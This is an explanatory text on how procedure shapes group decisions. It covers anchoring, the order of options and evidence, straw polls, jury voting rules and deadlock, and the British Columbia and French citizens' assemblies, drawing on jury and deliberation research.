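An anchor may influence even jurors who are skeptical of it. A juror who calls a $2 million demand ridiculous may propose $800,000, but might have proposed $300,000 if the lawyer had named no sum. The Arizona recordings cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers could not replay the same trial with a smaller request. Lawyers also ask for more when injuries are worse, so large requests and large awards would go together even without anchoring.

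### Which option comes first

The order in which people consider options can bias a decision even when the decision involves no numbers. In *Considering the Harshest Verdict First*, Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien (1986) told some participants to consider the possible verdicts in a murder case from harshest to most lenient, the usual order in real trials. Others started with the lenient verdicts. In both experiments, people who started with the harshest verdict gave significantly harsher verdicts.

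The researchers think people treat the first option as a hypothesis and look for evidence that supports it. The same could happen in a citizens' assembly on sugary drinks. Members who first discuss a ban would spend the morning looking for harms serious enough to justify it, while members who begin with clearer labels may decide by lunch that labels are enough.

The order of evidence also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982) kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the prosecution's witnesses. Mock jurors gave the most guilty verdicts when the strongest testimony came first. But when 160 undergraduates read trial excerpts with either the prosecution or the defense first, the side that came last had the advantage. An organizer therefore cannot make an expert panel fair by giving the weaker side a supposedly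 better slot.

The order in which people consider cases can affect how they decide them. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), psychologists have rarely tested this in law but have firmly established it for moral dilemmas. For example, someone who has just said that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five people may then refuse to divert a runaway train toward one person to save five others. People want to be consistent, so they give the first case more weight.

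An agenda can even decide the result when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a town can afford a park, a pool or a library, and the council has three equal factions with these preferences:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pool | Library | Park |
| B | Library | Park | Pool |
| C | Park | Pool | Library |

If the council votes on two options at a time, the pool beats the library, the library beats the park, and the park beats the pool, each by two factions to one. The option that enters last therefore wins. A chair who wants the library can hold the first vote between the park and the pool, which the park wins, and then put the park against the library.

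Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried this outside the laboratory. In 1978 they reported that they had written the agenda for a flying club choosing a new fleet of aircraft, and that the club had picked the fleet they had designed it to produce. A chair needs to know the members' preferences to do this reliably, but an agenda that nobody designed to steer the group can change the result just as much.

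The order in which a group decides separate issues can also matter. Corfman, Steckel and Lehmann (1990), in *Longitudinal Patterns of Group Decisions*, found that when members felt equally strongly, those who had lost earlier decisions tended to win later ones, apparently because the group wanted to be fair. This may keep a committee friendly, but it means a proposal's chances depend partly on who lost the previous vote, so an important issue that comes second may go to the side that lost the first.

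### Straw polls

A straw poll is an unofficial vote before the final one. About two thirds of juries take one within the first 30 minutes, according to Academy of Management Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions*. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in their study of American juries that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. This does not show that the ballot caused the result, because the majority may have had the better case.

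To test the effect of polling, James Davis and colleagues (1988) ran six-person mock juries that started evenly divided, and controlled when the members voted and in what order. Members who voted later responded to the votes they had just heard. For example, if the three jurors who favored conviction voted first, the fourth juror seemed to face a majority, although the jury was evenly split.

The format of a poll may also matter. Michael Johnson and colleagues gave 93 groups of students information about three terrorism suspects and asked which was the greatest threat. No member had all the facts about any suspect, so this was a hidden-profile task. Each group took a straw poll, discussed the suspects and voted again. In plurality polls, each member chose one suspect; in ranked-choice polls, members ranked all three; and in multivoting, each member divided ten votes among them.

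| Straw poll | Correct in the straw poll | Correct in the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6% | 31% |
| Ranked choice | 7% | 32% |
| Multivoting | 30% | 45% |

Johnson recommends multivoting and says that it makes people think harder before the discussion. Someone dividing ten votes may give six to one suspect and four to another, which shows the group that she is unsure. The experiment only modestly supports this advice. Each format had 31 groups, so the difference in final votes amounts to about four groups and could easily be chance. The plurality groups also improved more during the discussion than the multivoting groups, which suggests that a poor first vote did not prevent them from changing their minds. All 93 groups took some kind of poll, so the results do not show whether a group does better without one.

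### The same people in ten different worlds

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether a few early answers could determine which political party takes up an issue. They recruited 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned them to ten separate "worlds" of about 227 people. Each person agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers or a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers chose statements that did not already divide the parties much.

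In two of the worlds, people answered with no information about anyone else. In the other eight, the color of the text showed which party had agreed more often so far, blue for Democrats and red for Republicans. Every answer updated the color for the next person in that world. Participants never spoke to one another and did not know that other worlds existed.

The average gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans was 29 percentage points in the worlds with colored text and 10 points in the worlds without it. But the party that favored a statement often differed from one world to the next. Thirteen of the 20 statements drew more support from Democrats in at least one world and more from Republicans in at least one other. In two worlds, Democrats favored a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others the parties had swapped sides. Between any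 two of the eight worlds, the probability that the parties had swapped places on a statement was 49 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

The party gap among the first ten people to respond to a statement strongly predicted the gap among everyone who followed in the same world, with a correlation of 0.67. Opinion in the worlds without colored text was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.18 (Macy and colleagues give 0.43 elsewhere in the paper).

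Macy and colleagues then repeated the experiment as a game with 2,310 new participants, who could win $100 by predicting which party would agree more. Participants had to choose an explanation for the party's position before predicting, and gave their own opinions only afterward. The researchers expected the game to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but the game weakened that influence. The correlation with the first ten people fell to 0.42, while the correlation with opinion in the uninfluenced worlds rose to 0.69. Macy and colleagues think the explanation task drew attention to the issue itself. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

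The experiment's conditions favored early influence. The topics were unfamiliar, nobody offered arguments, and people could answer in seconds. The display showed which party was ahead but not by how much, so a one-vote lead looked the same as a landslide.

That design affects whether early accidents last. Macy and colleagues borrowed the idea of parallel worlds from Music Lab, an experiment in which unknown songs became hits in some worlds and flops in others. Arnout van de Rijt later reanalyzed the Music Lab data and found that the song rankings were slowly converging toward those in the worlds where listeners couldn't influence each other. Macy and colleagues found no such convergence in their data, but they had deliberately left out the numbers that would let people correct an early accident. They accept that convergence might occur if the experiment ran indefinitely.

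### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to protect against the first speaker's influence is to have everyone write down an answer before anyone talks. In the library example, the private figures would still average $30 million whatever the speaking order. However, de Wilde and colleagues found that anchors affect individual preferences early, so members should write their answers before they open the briefing. Answers they write afterward already reflect the briefing's influence.

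Writing down an early answer also carries a risk. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo had students note which verdict they favored as they read a case. The students' tentative leanings biased how they saw new evidence, even though they had all watched a 20-minute video warning against hasty conclusions. People probably form such leanings whether or not they write them down. An organizer can reduce the risk by asking for a range or a list of considerations instead of a verdict.

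When a number has to appear in the briefing, the moderator can ask members to argue against it. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues tried this in 2000 with German car experts who valued a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. The gap between the two sets of valuations shrank from about 1,000 marks to about 350 when the experimenter asked the experts why the price they had heard might be wrong. This takes only a few minutes, but somebody first has to notice that the number is an anchor. Asking members to explain how they reached their figure also reduced anchoring in the studies by de Wilde and colleagues, though it may make the discussion slower and more guarded.

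Another option is to present a low number alongside a high one. Defense lawyers can answer a large demand with a much smaller sum, but Campbell and colleagues report that many are afraid to, because jurors might take it as an admission of liability. A public meeting doesn't have this problem, but whoever picks the two numbers can still influence the result. If a briefing offers $20,000 and $120,000 for the footbridge, members may drift toward the midpoint of $70,000, and raising the higher number to $400,000 moves the midpoint to $210,000. A table of what similar bridges have cost is safer, because those figures are evidence of what this one might cost.

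Organizers can randomize the order of speakers, options and experts. This fits the evidence on witnesses, in which the advantage sometimes went to the first side and sometimes to the last. But randomization cancels these biases only across many groups, and the order drawn for a single committee can still bias its decision. If it has time, a single group can instead consider the options twice, the second time in reverse order.

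Avoiding early public votes protects members from the pressure that Davis and colleagues found, and deliberative polls already forbid a show of hands. With a secret ballot, an organizer can learn where people stand without revealing any one person's view. However, the University of Oregon's *Jury Performance* notes that juries that use secret ballots more often fail to agree on a verdict. This may be a drawback only for the court, because some of those jurors would otherwise have given in.

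Hiding votes can also hide information. In one set of laboratory elections, sequential voting pooled voters' information better than simultaneous voting, although later voters gained at the expense of early ones. In another experiment, sequential voting did not produce significantly more true-majority results. A reasonable compromise is to let members share facts and reasons from the start but keep their conclusions private until late in the discussion.

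An organizer with enough participants can borrow the parallel-worlds design by giving two or more groups the same question and briefing. One group discusses the strongest measure first and another the weakest, and neither hears how the other is leaning. This doubles the cost of moderators and rooms. If the groups reach similar conclusions, the order probably did not matter much. If they differ by more than groups usually do by chance, the organizer should report both results and bring the groups together to explain their reasons before anyone votes.

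## Choosing what the group must decide and by what vote

A discussion can end with a private questionnaire, a statement that everybody accepts, or a binding vote. The organizer has to choose how it will end before the first meeting, because people argue differently when they need one another's agreement.

### Private answers, consensus and verdicts

Suppose ten residents discuss whether to close a street to cars on weekends. If each rates the plan privately afterward, as in a deliberative poll, one resident can stay at 2 out of 10 while the other nine settle on 8, and the nine have no need to persuade her. If the moderator asks for a joint recommendation, they have a reason to press her to agree. If the group's vote decides whether the street closes, the number of votes required also matters, and failing to agree has consequences. In an American criminal trial, for example, a hung jury (one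 that cannot reach a verdict) leads to a mistrial, and the government may then prosecute the defendant again (Povilonis 2026, *Nonunanimous Acquittals*).

A request for consensus makes it hard to interpret any convergence that follows. If the residents' private ratings are widely spread before the discussion and close together after it, the residents may have persuaded one another. They may also have given way to finish the statement and then marked ratings that matched it, since few people like to contradict themselves so soon. The Colorado groups were told to seek consensus, and their private opinions narrowed sharply. Participants in the 21 pooled deliberative polls had no such instructions, and their opinions hardly narrowed. But the polls also had briefings, moderators and mixed groups, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction. A better test would give similar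 groups the same briefing, ask half of them for a joint statement, and compare everyone's private ratings that day and a month later.

A joint decision can also hide disagreement. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) analyzed the deliberations of the 50 Arizona civil juries that Diamond's team had filmed. One foreperson disagreed with the verdict but signed it on behalf of the whole jury, so the court's records show a unanimous jury. She told the others that it didn't matter because they needed only six votes. Several jurors on other unanimous juries wrote afterward that they would have chosen a different verdict on their own.

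### How often the first majority wins

Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had first split, and found that the first-ballot majority won more than 90 percent of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, calls the majority's success one of the most widely replicated findings in jury research. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to the chemical that develops a photograph, which only brings out the picture already on the negative.

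But juries often talk for a long time before they vote. If three jurors change their minds in the first hour and the jury then votes nine to three, the researchers will count the nine as the starting majority and miss the persuasion that produced it. Former jurors may also misremember the vote, perhaps in a way that makes the verdict look more settled than it was.

The starting majority also has a strong influence in mock juries, which avoid both problems because researchers can ask each juror for a verdict before anyone speaks. In a model that the psychologist James Davis developed from such experiments, a side that starts with at least two thirds of the jurors wins, and otherwise the jury hangs. Later simulations suggest that a jury reliably convicts if at least three quarters of its members initially favor conviction, and probably acquits if at least half initially favor acquittal.

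An initial majority has less influence when jurors have more than two options. In a large experiment with four possible verdicts, 13 of 69 mock juries did not return the verdict that the initial majority preferred. Nine of them returned a different verdict and four were hung. Most questions for citizens' assemblies also have more than two answers.

A minority may give way because the majority has better arguments, or because standing alone is unpleasant. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but much less often if one other person answered correctly. Jurors face harder questions and have more time to discuss them, so Asch's percentages do not apply directly. But the effect of a single ally is still a reason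 to avoid leaving one dissenter alone.

### The same murder trial under three rules

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington ran the four-verdict experiment and published it in 1983 as *Inside the Jury*. *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) describes it in detail. They recruited volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties and showed every jury the same videotaped trial of a man who had stabbed another man outside a bar and claimed self-defense. The jurors could convict him of first-degree murder, second-degree murder or manslaughter, or find him not guilty. The researchers randomly assigned each twelve-person jury a rule requiring twelve, ten or eight members to agree on a verdict, with 23 juries under each rule. None of the 69 juries acquitted the man.

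| Votes needed | Juries choosing first-degree murder | Juries choosing second-degree murder | Juries choosing manslaughter | Hung juries | Average minutes of deliberation | Average number of outvoted jurors, when the jury reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 138 | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 103 | 1.6 |
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 75 | 2.9 |

The juries that needed only eight votes finished in a little over half the time. The researchers also described two styles of deliberation. A verdict-driven jury votes early, and its members then argue for the verdicts they have chosen. An evidence-driven jury works out together what happened on the night of the stabbing before turning to the verdicts. Juries that could outvote their dissenters voted sooner and were slightly more likely to be verdict-driven. Members of their small factions spoke less, and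 their large factions grew faster.

Hastie and his colleagues thought first-degree murder was too harsh a verdict for this case, and they pointed out that only juries under the two majority rules returned it. This evidence is weaker than the findings on time and style. If the rule made no difference, all six first-degree verdicts would still fall among the 46 majority-rule juries about 8 percent of the time. The juries that needed ten votes also happened to have the most members who favored first-degree murder at the start (28 percent, against 21 percent in the unanimous juries). To account for this, the researchers compared only the juries in which four to six members started with that view. None of the five unanimous juries in this group returned a first-degree verdict, while four of the ten that needed ten votes did. With so few juries, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about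 15 percent of the time.

Saltzburg doubts that a first-degree murder verdict was a mistake, arguing that a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four verdicts. The real trial had ended in a conviction for second-degree murder, and the researchers and actors apparently knew this, which may have influenced how they presented the case. He also suspects that unanimous juries favor second-degree murder because it is a compromise. The jurors' initial preferences support this. Only about a quarter of jurors started with second-degree murder, but when those with a preference are ranked from harshest to most lenient, the middle juror favored it. Thirty-nine of the 69 juries settled on it, perhaps because it was the verdict that jurors on both sides could most easily accept.

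Saltzburg also criticizes the jurors' instructions, which did not include a direction to majority-rule jurors to hear out the minority after they had enough votes. Many of these jurors knew that American juries are normally unanimous, so they may have thought the researchers wanted them to stop at eight or ten votes. He drafted an instruction that would tell jurors to keep going until everyone has spoken and further discussion would not change the verdict. A new experiment could test whether this short instruction removes most of the difference between the rules.

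Jurors on majority-rule juries rated their deliberations as less thorough and their fellow jurors as less open-minded. But members of juries that needed ten votes, including those who were outvoted, were the most confident in their verdicts.

### What real juries did once they had enough votes

In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict defendants without a unanimous jury, a ruling it reversed in 2020. Byron White, writing for the majority, expected jurors to outvote a minority only after reasoned discussion had stopped being useful, while William O. Douglas expected them to stop listening as soon as they had the votes. Most of the evidence on which of them was right came from mock juries until Diamond's team filmed the Arizona civil juries, in which six of the eight jurors must agree.

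Both justices were partly right. Thirty-three of the 50 juries reached unanimous verdicts on every claim, one was hung, and 16 outvoted at least one member. On one jury, seven members favored a modest award and kept talking to the eighth, who wanted more money for the plaintiff. They applauded when she finally joined them. On another jury, a man thought the plaintiff was entirely to blame for an accident. The foreperson asked the bailiff whether the man could go home, and then told him, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you."

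On a third jury, the members were signing a verdict for the defendant while the one dissenter explained why the plaintiff deserved a small sum. Two signers said they could see her point, but another replied that they were already signing. The judge would also have awarded the plaintiff something.

In 37 of the 50 cases, somebody mentioned the six-vote rule before the verdict, and in 12 of those it came up within the first ten minutes. Early mentions were about twice as common on juries that ended with dissenters (6 of 16) as on unanimous ones (6 of 33). The numbers are small, and jurors may mention the rule early because they can already see that somebody disagrees.

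After the trials, jurors rated their deliberations on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Outvoted jurors | Jurors who outvoted them | Jurors on unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How influential were you? | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| How open-minded were the others? | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly did the jury consider everyone's views? | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Even jurors in the majority on divided juries rated their deliberations as less thorough than jurors on unanimous juries did. The divided juries may have had harder cases, though their members did not describe the evidence as more difficult or the case as closer.

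Diamond and colleagues found no sign in the 16 divided juries that majority verdicts protect a jury from an eccentric member, as their supporters often say. The outvoted jurors resembled the others in age, education and occupation, spoke as much, and gave reasons based on the evidence. One had correctly understood an instruction that the majority had misread, but the jury stopped discussing it when the majority found that it had enough votes.

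While each jury deliberated, the judge wrote down a verdict of their own. Judges sided with the dissenters in six of the divided cases and with the majority in eight, but they disagreed with only about one in five unanimous juries. We can't tell who was right in any of these cases, but the dissenters clearly had reasonable views.

The films can't show what the same juries would have done under a unanimity rule. Lawyers and their clients agreed to filming in only 22 percent of the eligible trials, and those who agreed may have had less to hide.

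### Whether discussion favors acquittal

Mock juries that start evenly divided acquit more often than they convict. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reviewed the early experiments in 1988 and found that a faction favoring acquittal was more likely to win than a faction of the same size favoring conviction. Researchers call this the leniency effect. *A Jury of One* also describes how a few jurors who favor acquittal can persuade the rest more easily than a few who favor conviction.

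The most likely cause of the advantage for acquittal is the instruction to convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. A juror who favors acquittal needs to raise only one reasonable doubt, while a juror who favors conviction has to answer all of them. MacCoun and Kerr tested this in an experiment. The advantage appeared when mock jurors used the reasonable-doubt standard and disappeared when they only had to decide which side had the stronger evidence.

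Studies of real juries do not clearly show the effect. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, examined 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Of the juries in which neither side had two thirds of the first vote, 75 percent convicted. But Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that such field studies may code their data in a biased way. First ballots can also mislead here, because in a strong case a jury may be evenly split on an early vote only because several members are still undecided, and it will then convict.

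Kalven and Zeisel compared juries with judges by asking the judges in about 3,500 jury trials what verdict they would have reached. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of trials, the jury was more lenient in 19 percent, and it was harsher in 3 percent. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* found a similar imbalance in more than 300 later trials. The jurors may have been more lenient than the judge before they started talking, so these results do not show that discussion makes juries lenient.

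An organizer can create a similar effect without intending to. When a citizens' assembly may recommend a change only if it is "clearly" better than the present law, defenders of the present law need only one good objection. That may be the right standard, but the organizer should choose it deliberately and tell the participants.

### How a jury can award more than its median member wanted

Discussion seems to push punitive damages the other way, toward severity. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed them into more than 500 mock juries. Each person privately chose a punishment for a company that had harmed somebody, and then the jury agreed on one. On a bounded scale of how severely to punish, the juries followed the usual pattern of group polarization, in which those that leaned toward severity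 became more severe and those that leaned toward leniency became more lenient. Dollar awards, however, were usually higher than the median (middle) private choice of the jury's members.

Consider a jury of six whose members privately choose these awards:

| Juror | Private choice |
|---|---|
| Ravi | $100,000 |
| Sofia | $200,000 |
| Tom | $300,000 |
| Uma | $500,000 |
| Victor | $1,000,000 |
| Wendy | $3,000,000 |

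The median is $400,000, halfway between Tom's figure and Uma's. If the jurors average their figures, they will award $850,000, which is more than twice the median and higher than four of the six jurors wanted, even though nobody has changed anyone's mind. The average is so much higher because awards cannot go below zero but have no upper limit, so one high figure can raise the average far more than one low figure can reduce it.

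Now suppose Wendy points out that the company earns $850,000 in a morning. Ravi, Sofia and Tom double their figures, and Uma moves to $1 million. The average is now about $1.03 million and the median has risen to $800,000, so private opinion has shifted along with the award. Schkade and colleagues think something like this second step is the main cause. They describe a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which people find it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one, since few jurors want to speak up for a company that has injured a child.

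Sunstein reported that 27 percent of awards matched or exceeded the highest figure from any one member. Averaging alone cannot explain these awards, because the average of unequal figures is always below the highest. Some of these juries may have started close together, so that a small rise was enough to reach the top figure, but jurors must have influenced each other in at least some cases.

Earlier research by Diamond and Jonathan Casper found that the median of the jurors' private choices was the best predictor of a jury's award. That is compatible with the severity shift, because the median can still predict awards well if they consistently exceed it by a similar amount.

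The voting rule could change the result. If the six jurors choose between $850,000 and $400,000, and each votes for the figure closer to his or her own, $400,000 wins by four votes to two. A majority vote between pairs of figures favors the median, while a jury that must be unanimous has to offer Wendy something. But in a mock-jury experiment by Davis and colleagues, juries that needed only a two-thirds majority gave much more variable awards than juries that had to be unanimous. When a jury can ignore some of its members, its award depends on fewer people and so varies more.

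An organizer who needs a sum from a group can ask members to write down their figures after the discussion and take the median. Extreme figures distort a median less than an average, but one-sided arguments can still shift the result. The moderator could also ask the group to list reasons for a lower sum, since members are less likely to offer them.

### Size and deadlock

English and American juries traditionally had twelve members, and *Better by the Dozen* reports that this remained so throughout the colonial period. In 1970, the Supreme Court allowed states to use six-person juries in criminal cases. Experiments on jury size have given modest results. One study reviewed by Devine and colleagues found that larger juries tended to hang more often. Another found that people took part more equally in six-person juries, but that size did not affect verdicts or the time they took.

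Few experiments include enough juries to detect how jury size affects the representation of minority views, but arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose one person in ten holds some view, and a court picks jurors at random. A jury of twelve will include at least one person who holds that view about 72% of the time, and a jury of six about 47% of the time.

| | Jury of 6 | Jury of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds the view | 53% | 28% |
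| Exactly one person holds it | 35% | 38% |
| At least two people hold it | 11% | 34% |

A jury of twelve is about three times as likely as a jury of six to include two people who hold the view, so neither has to defend it alone.

Deadlock is rare in civil cases, though courts worry about it. Diamond and colleagues report that 0.8 percent of federal civil juries, which have to be unanimous, hung between 1980 and 1997. In Delaware, where twelve jurors had to agree, the figure was 2.7 percent. Hung juries are more common in criminal cases, at about 6.2 percent in large urban courts. Allowing ten of twelve jurors to decide would lower that rate only to about 3.6 percent, because 58 percent of hung criminal juries end with at least three dissenters.

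Mock juries are a poor guide to how often real juries hang. Twelve-person mock juries that start with four to eight members on each side hang between 29 and 71 percent of the time, partly because researchers often stop them after half an hour.

Where the law allows majority verdicts, juries often use them. About a third of civil juries in Arizona and Ohio returned divided verdicts, as did 57 percent in Kentucky. But where the law requires unanimity, only a few percent of civil juries hang, so most jurors who would be outvoted under a majority rule must end up agreeing when the verdict has to be unanimous. Diamond and colleagues think that unanimity makes the majority work harder to persuade them. But some probably give in because they are tired and want to go home, and a unanimous verdict doesn't show which jurors changed their minds.

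A theoretical argument also counts against unanimity. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out that under a unanimity rule a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose that guilt and innocence initially seem equally likely, and that each of twelve jurors then gets a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time. One juror's impression is that the defendant is innocent. If she assumes that the other eleven vote according to their own impressions, her vote matters only when all eleven have seen signs of guilt. In that case the odds of guilt are nearly 4,800 to one, even counting her own impression, so she votes to convict. If every juror reasons this way, the jury may convict an innocent person even though several jurors doubted the person's guilt. The model leaves out discussion, in which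 real jurors can tell one another what they think, so the danger it describes is for groups that vote without talking or whose members hide their doubts.

### Four endings compared

| Ending | Protects | Risks | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Minority arguments, because the majority needs every vote | Pressure on holdouts; deadlock; compromises that nobody believes in | The last dissenters give in without hearing or offering a new reason |
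| Supermajority, such as five sixths | Most minority arguments, and the group's ability to finish despite one or two holdouts | The majority stops listening once it has enough votes | Members count votes in the first few minutes |
| Simple majority | Speed, and protection against a small group blocking a decision | Nearly half the members may be ignored | The group votes before it has discussed the evidence, and the losing side falls silent |
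| No group decision | Each person's independence | Nobody has to answer an objection, and the organizer gets no joint proposal | Members cannot explain the other side's case |

Unanimity is practical for a jury of twelve, but hardly for a citizens' assembly of a hundred, which would nearly always include a few determined holdouts. Assemblies therefore need some kind of majority vote, and organizers have to keep the majority from ending the discussion early. Under the American Bar Association's principles for civil juries, at least five sixths of the jurors must agree, and they must deliberate for a reasonable time even if they have enough votes on the first ballot (Fitzpatrick, 2022, *American Bar Association Principles for Juries and Jury Trials*).

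Three American states go further by requiring unanimity at first and accepting a divided civil verdict only after six hours. This gives the majority a reason to persuade dissenters and limits how long dissenters have to hold out. However, a majority that knows about the deadline can wait for it. An organizer could keep the deadline secret, but participants may resent this when they find out.

The threshold can differ by outcome. Povilonis points out that the US Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict but not to acquit. An assembly could likewise require four fifths of its members to recommend closing a hospital and a simple majority to recommend keeping it open. This protects people from a mistake that would be hard to undo, though it also favors keeping things as they are, even when that does harm.

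When a group does need full agreement, the wording of the request matters. The Ninth Circuit's *Duty to Deliberate*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, tells jurors to try for a unanimous verdict but not to change an honest belief "simply to reach a verdict". A moderator can read out a similar instruction before the final session.

Whatever the voting rule, the organizer should ask every member for a private answer immediately after the group decides, and again some weeks later. If nine of ten residents voted to close the street but only six of them privately support it, the group has made a decision without reaching consensus. The report of the meeting should include both numbers and the dissenters' reasons in their own words.

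## Running deliberation for months and checking what lasts

Most of the groups described so far met for an afternoon or a weekend, and researchers stopped surveying them within a few weeks. When an assembly meets for most of a year, small procedural effects have time to add up, and members have time to read on their own and to notice when somebody is steering them. Such assemblies are too expensive to run twice on the same question with different rules, so the evidence comes from people who observed single assemblies and from follow-up surveys of shorter events.

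### The British Columbia assembly

British Columbia set up its assembly after two odd elections. In 1996, the Liberals won the most votes but the New Democrats won the most seats. In 2001, the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats with 58 percent of the vote. The new government asked 160 citizens, drawn by lot from volunteers, to study how the province turns votes into seats, and promised a referendum on any change they recommended. The sociologist Amy Lang, who attended all but one of the weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of the members, describes what followed in *But is it For Real?* (2007).

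The learning phase took six weekends between January and March 2004. Two political scientists lectured on the world's voting systems, and members then discussed assigned questions in small groups that changed every weekend. Each group had to report its top preferences to the full assembly, so the reports tended to leave out minority views.

In May and June, members held 50 public hearings across the province, and about 2,850 people attended. Most speakers wanted a mixed member proportional system, in which people vote once for a local representative and once for a party, and extra party seats bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. Few members heard a new argument. Some campaigners annoyed members by giving the same presentation at several hearings and being unable to answer detailed questions about the system they were promoting.

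The deliberation phase ran from September to November. On its first weekend, small groups chose the values that mattered most to them, and the assembly settled on local representation, proportionality and voter choice. Every group ranked "strong majority government" as the least important value, which eliminated the best argument for the existing system before the main debate began. Only two systems fitted the chosen values: the mixed system and the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. In October, members voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, and the next day nearly all of them voted to recommend it to the public.

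Hardly anyone left the assembly. Redekop (2005), in *An Assessment of the Citizens’ Assembly on Electoral Reform*, counts eight members who withdrew and were replaced, and one later vacancy that was never filled. The assembly's views therefore changed because its members changed their minds, not because of turnover.

### When the members made up their minds

Lang reports that many members had already chosen a system by September, when the formal deliberation began. They were still willing to listen, but that month's guest speakers had little effect on them. Most of the persuasion had probably happened earlier, in small groups, on a private online forum, at meals and in the hotel bar. Goodin and Niemeyer found a similar pattern in a much smaller Australian jury, where opinions changed most while the jurors were still learning. Safeguards introduced only for the final debate may therefore come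 after most opinions have changed.

Members did not know how the others would vote, and the room gasped at the size of the margin when the result of the October ballot appeared. This is some evidence against a bandwagon on the final weekend, since people cannot follow a majority they are unaware of. The evidence on when members made up their minds is weaker, because Lang interviewed them after the assembly had finished. People who know the outcome may remember having been sure earlier than they were. Asking members privately every month would have given a better record.

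The rejection of the existing system may have begun even sooner. In *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, the policy scholar Richard French (2012) points to the first lecture, "Our Adversarial Political System", which said that systems like British Columbia's force choices into "for or against". Ratner, a researcher who sat in on a discussion group afterward, thought its members already sympathized with a less adversarial kind of politics. His observation cannot show whether the lecture created that sympathy, because people who volunteer for a year's work on electoral reform are probably already unhappy with the present system.

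Months of contact also changed how some members saw themselves. One woman from a rural area told Lang that she had never felt a divide between north and south until another member called rural people freeloaders, on about the second weekend. She then decided that the north needed a louder voice. A feminist member found that the representation of women and Indigenous people was nearly taboo and felt less able to argue for it. These are only two people, but they show that a sample that matches the population on the first day can fail to represent it several months later.

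### What the staff controlled

The assembly's staff wrote the curriculum, set the agendas and made most procedural decisions. They probably affected the outcome by ruling that the legislature had to stay at 79 seats, although the government's instructions did not say whether the assembly could recommend a larger one. A mixed system would have given some of those seats to party lists and so required larger districts, when the two largest already covered more than 160,000 square kilometers each. Several members later told Lang that the ruling had probably pushed the assembly toward the single transferable vote.

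The order of work may have had a similar effect. The staff suggested designing the single transferable vote first because it needed only about five decisions, while the mixed system needed 15 or 16. Members finished the first design in a weekend and went home pleased. The following weekend they struggled with the mixed system and left it incomplete, so when they voted, they were comparing a finished plan with an unfinished one. The simpler system may also have been the better choice, since simplicity is a reasonable point in its favor.

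Members questioned some of what the staff taught them. The lecturers presented stable one-party government as the main advantage of the existing system. In their small groups, members replied that stability also meant a government could ignore voters between elections. Some did their own research and shared it. When members asked the staff which system they preferred, the staff refused to say.

In the 2011 book *When Citizens Decide*, Patrick Fournier and four colleagues compared this assembly with similar ones in Ontario and the Netherlands. According to French, they found no bias in how staff presented the options, but thought it "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all". Two of the five were partly judging their own work, since Kenneth Carty had taught the British Columbia assembly and Jonathan Rose the Ontario one.

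The Ontario assembly went through almost the same process and recommended the mixed system. Fournier and his colleagues attribute the difference to members' values. French asks whether a second random group in either province would have reached the same conclusion as the first. Supporters of assemblies have to assume it would when they call the result the public's considered view. With one assembly in each province, nobody can separate the effect of members' values from their teachers' influence. A province could test for that influence by randomly splitting an assembly in two for the learning phase and giving each half different teachers.

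### France and Ireland

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate gave its experts a more active role. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 randomly selected people met for seven long weekends to propose fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels. They did most of the work in five groups, each with its own subject, such as housing or transport. Experts suggested ideas and commented on drafts, and lawyers turned the drafts into legal text. An adviser who comments at every session has many more chances to shape a proposal than a speaker who lectures once.

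Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded that the organizers and experts contributed a great deal but left the citizens free to choose. The full convention rejected a proposal for a 28-hour working week by about two to one, which shows that members could overrule one of their own groups, though that is easier than overruling an expert. The convention approved nearly everything else by large majorities, and most members were voting on subjects that other groups had studied.

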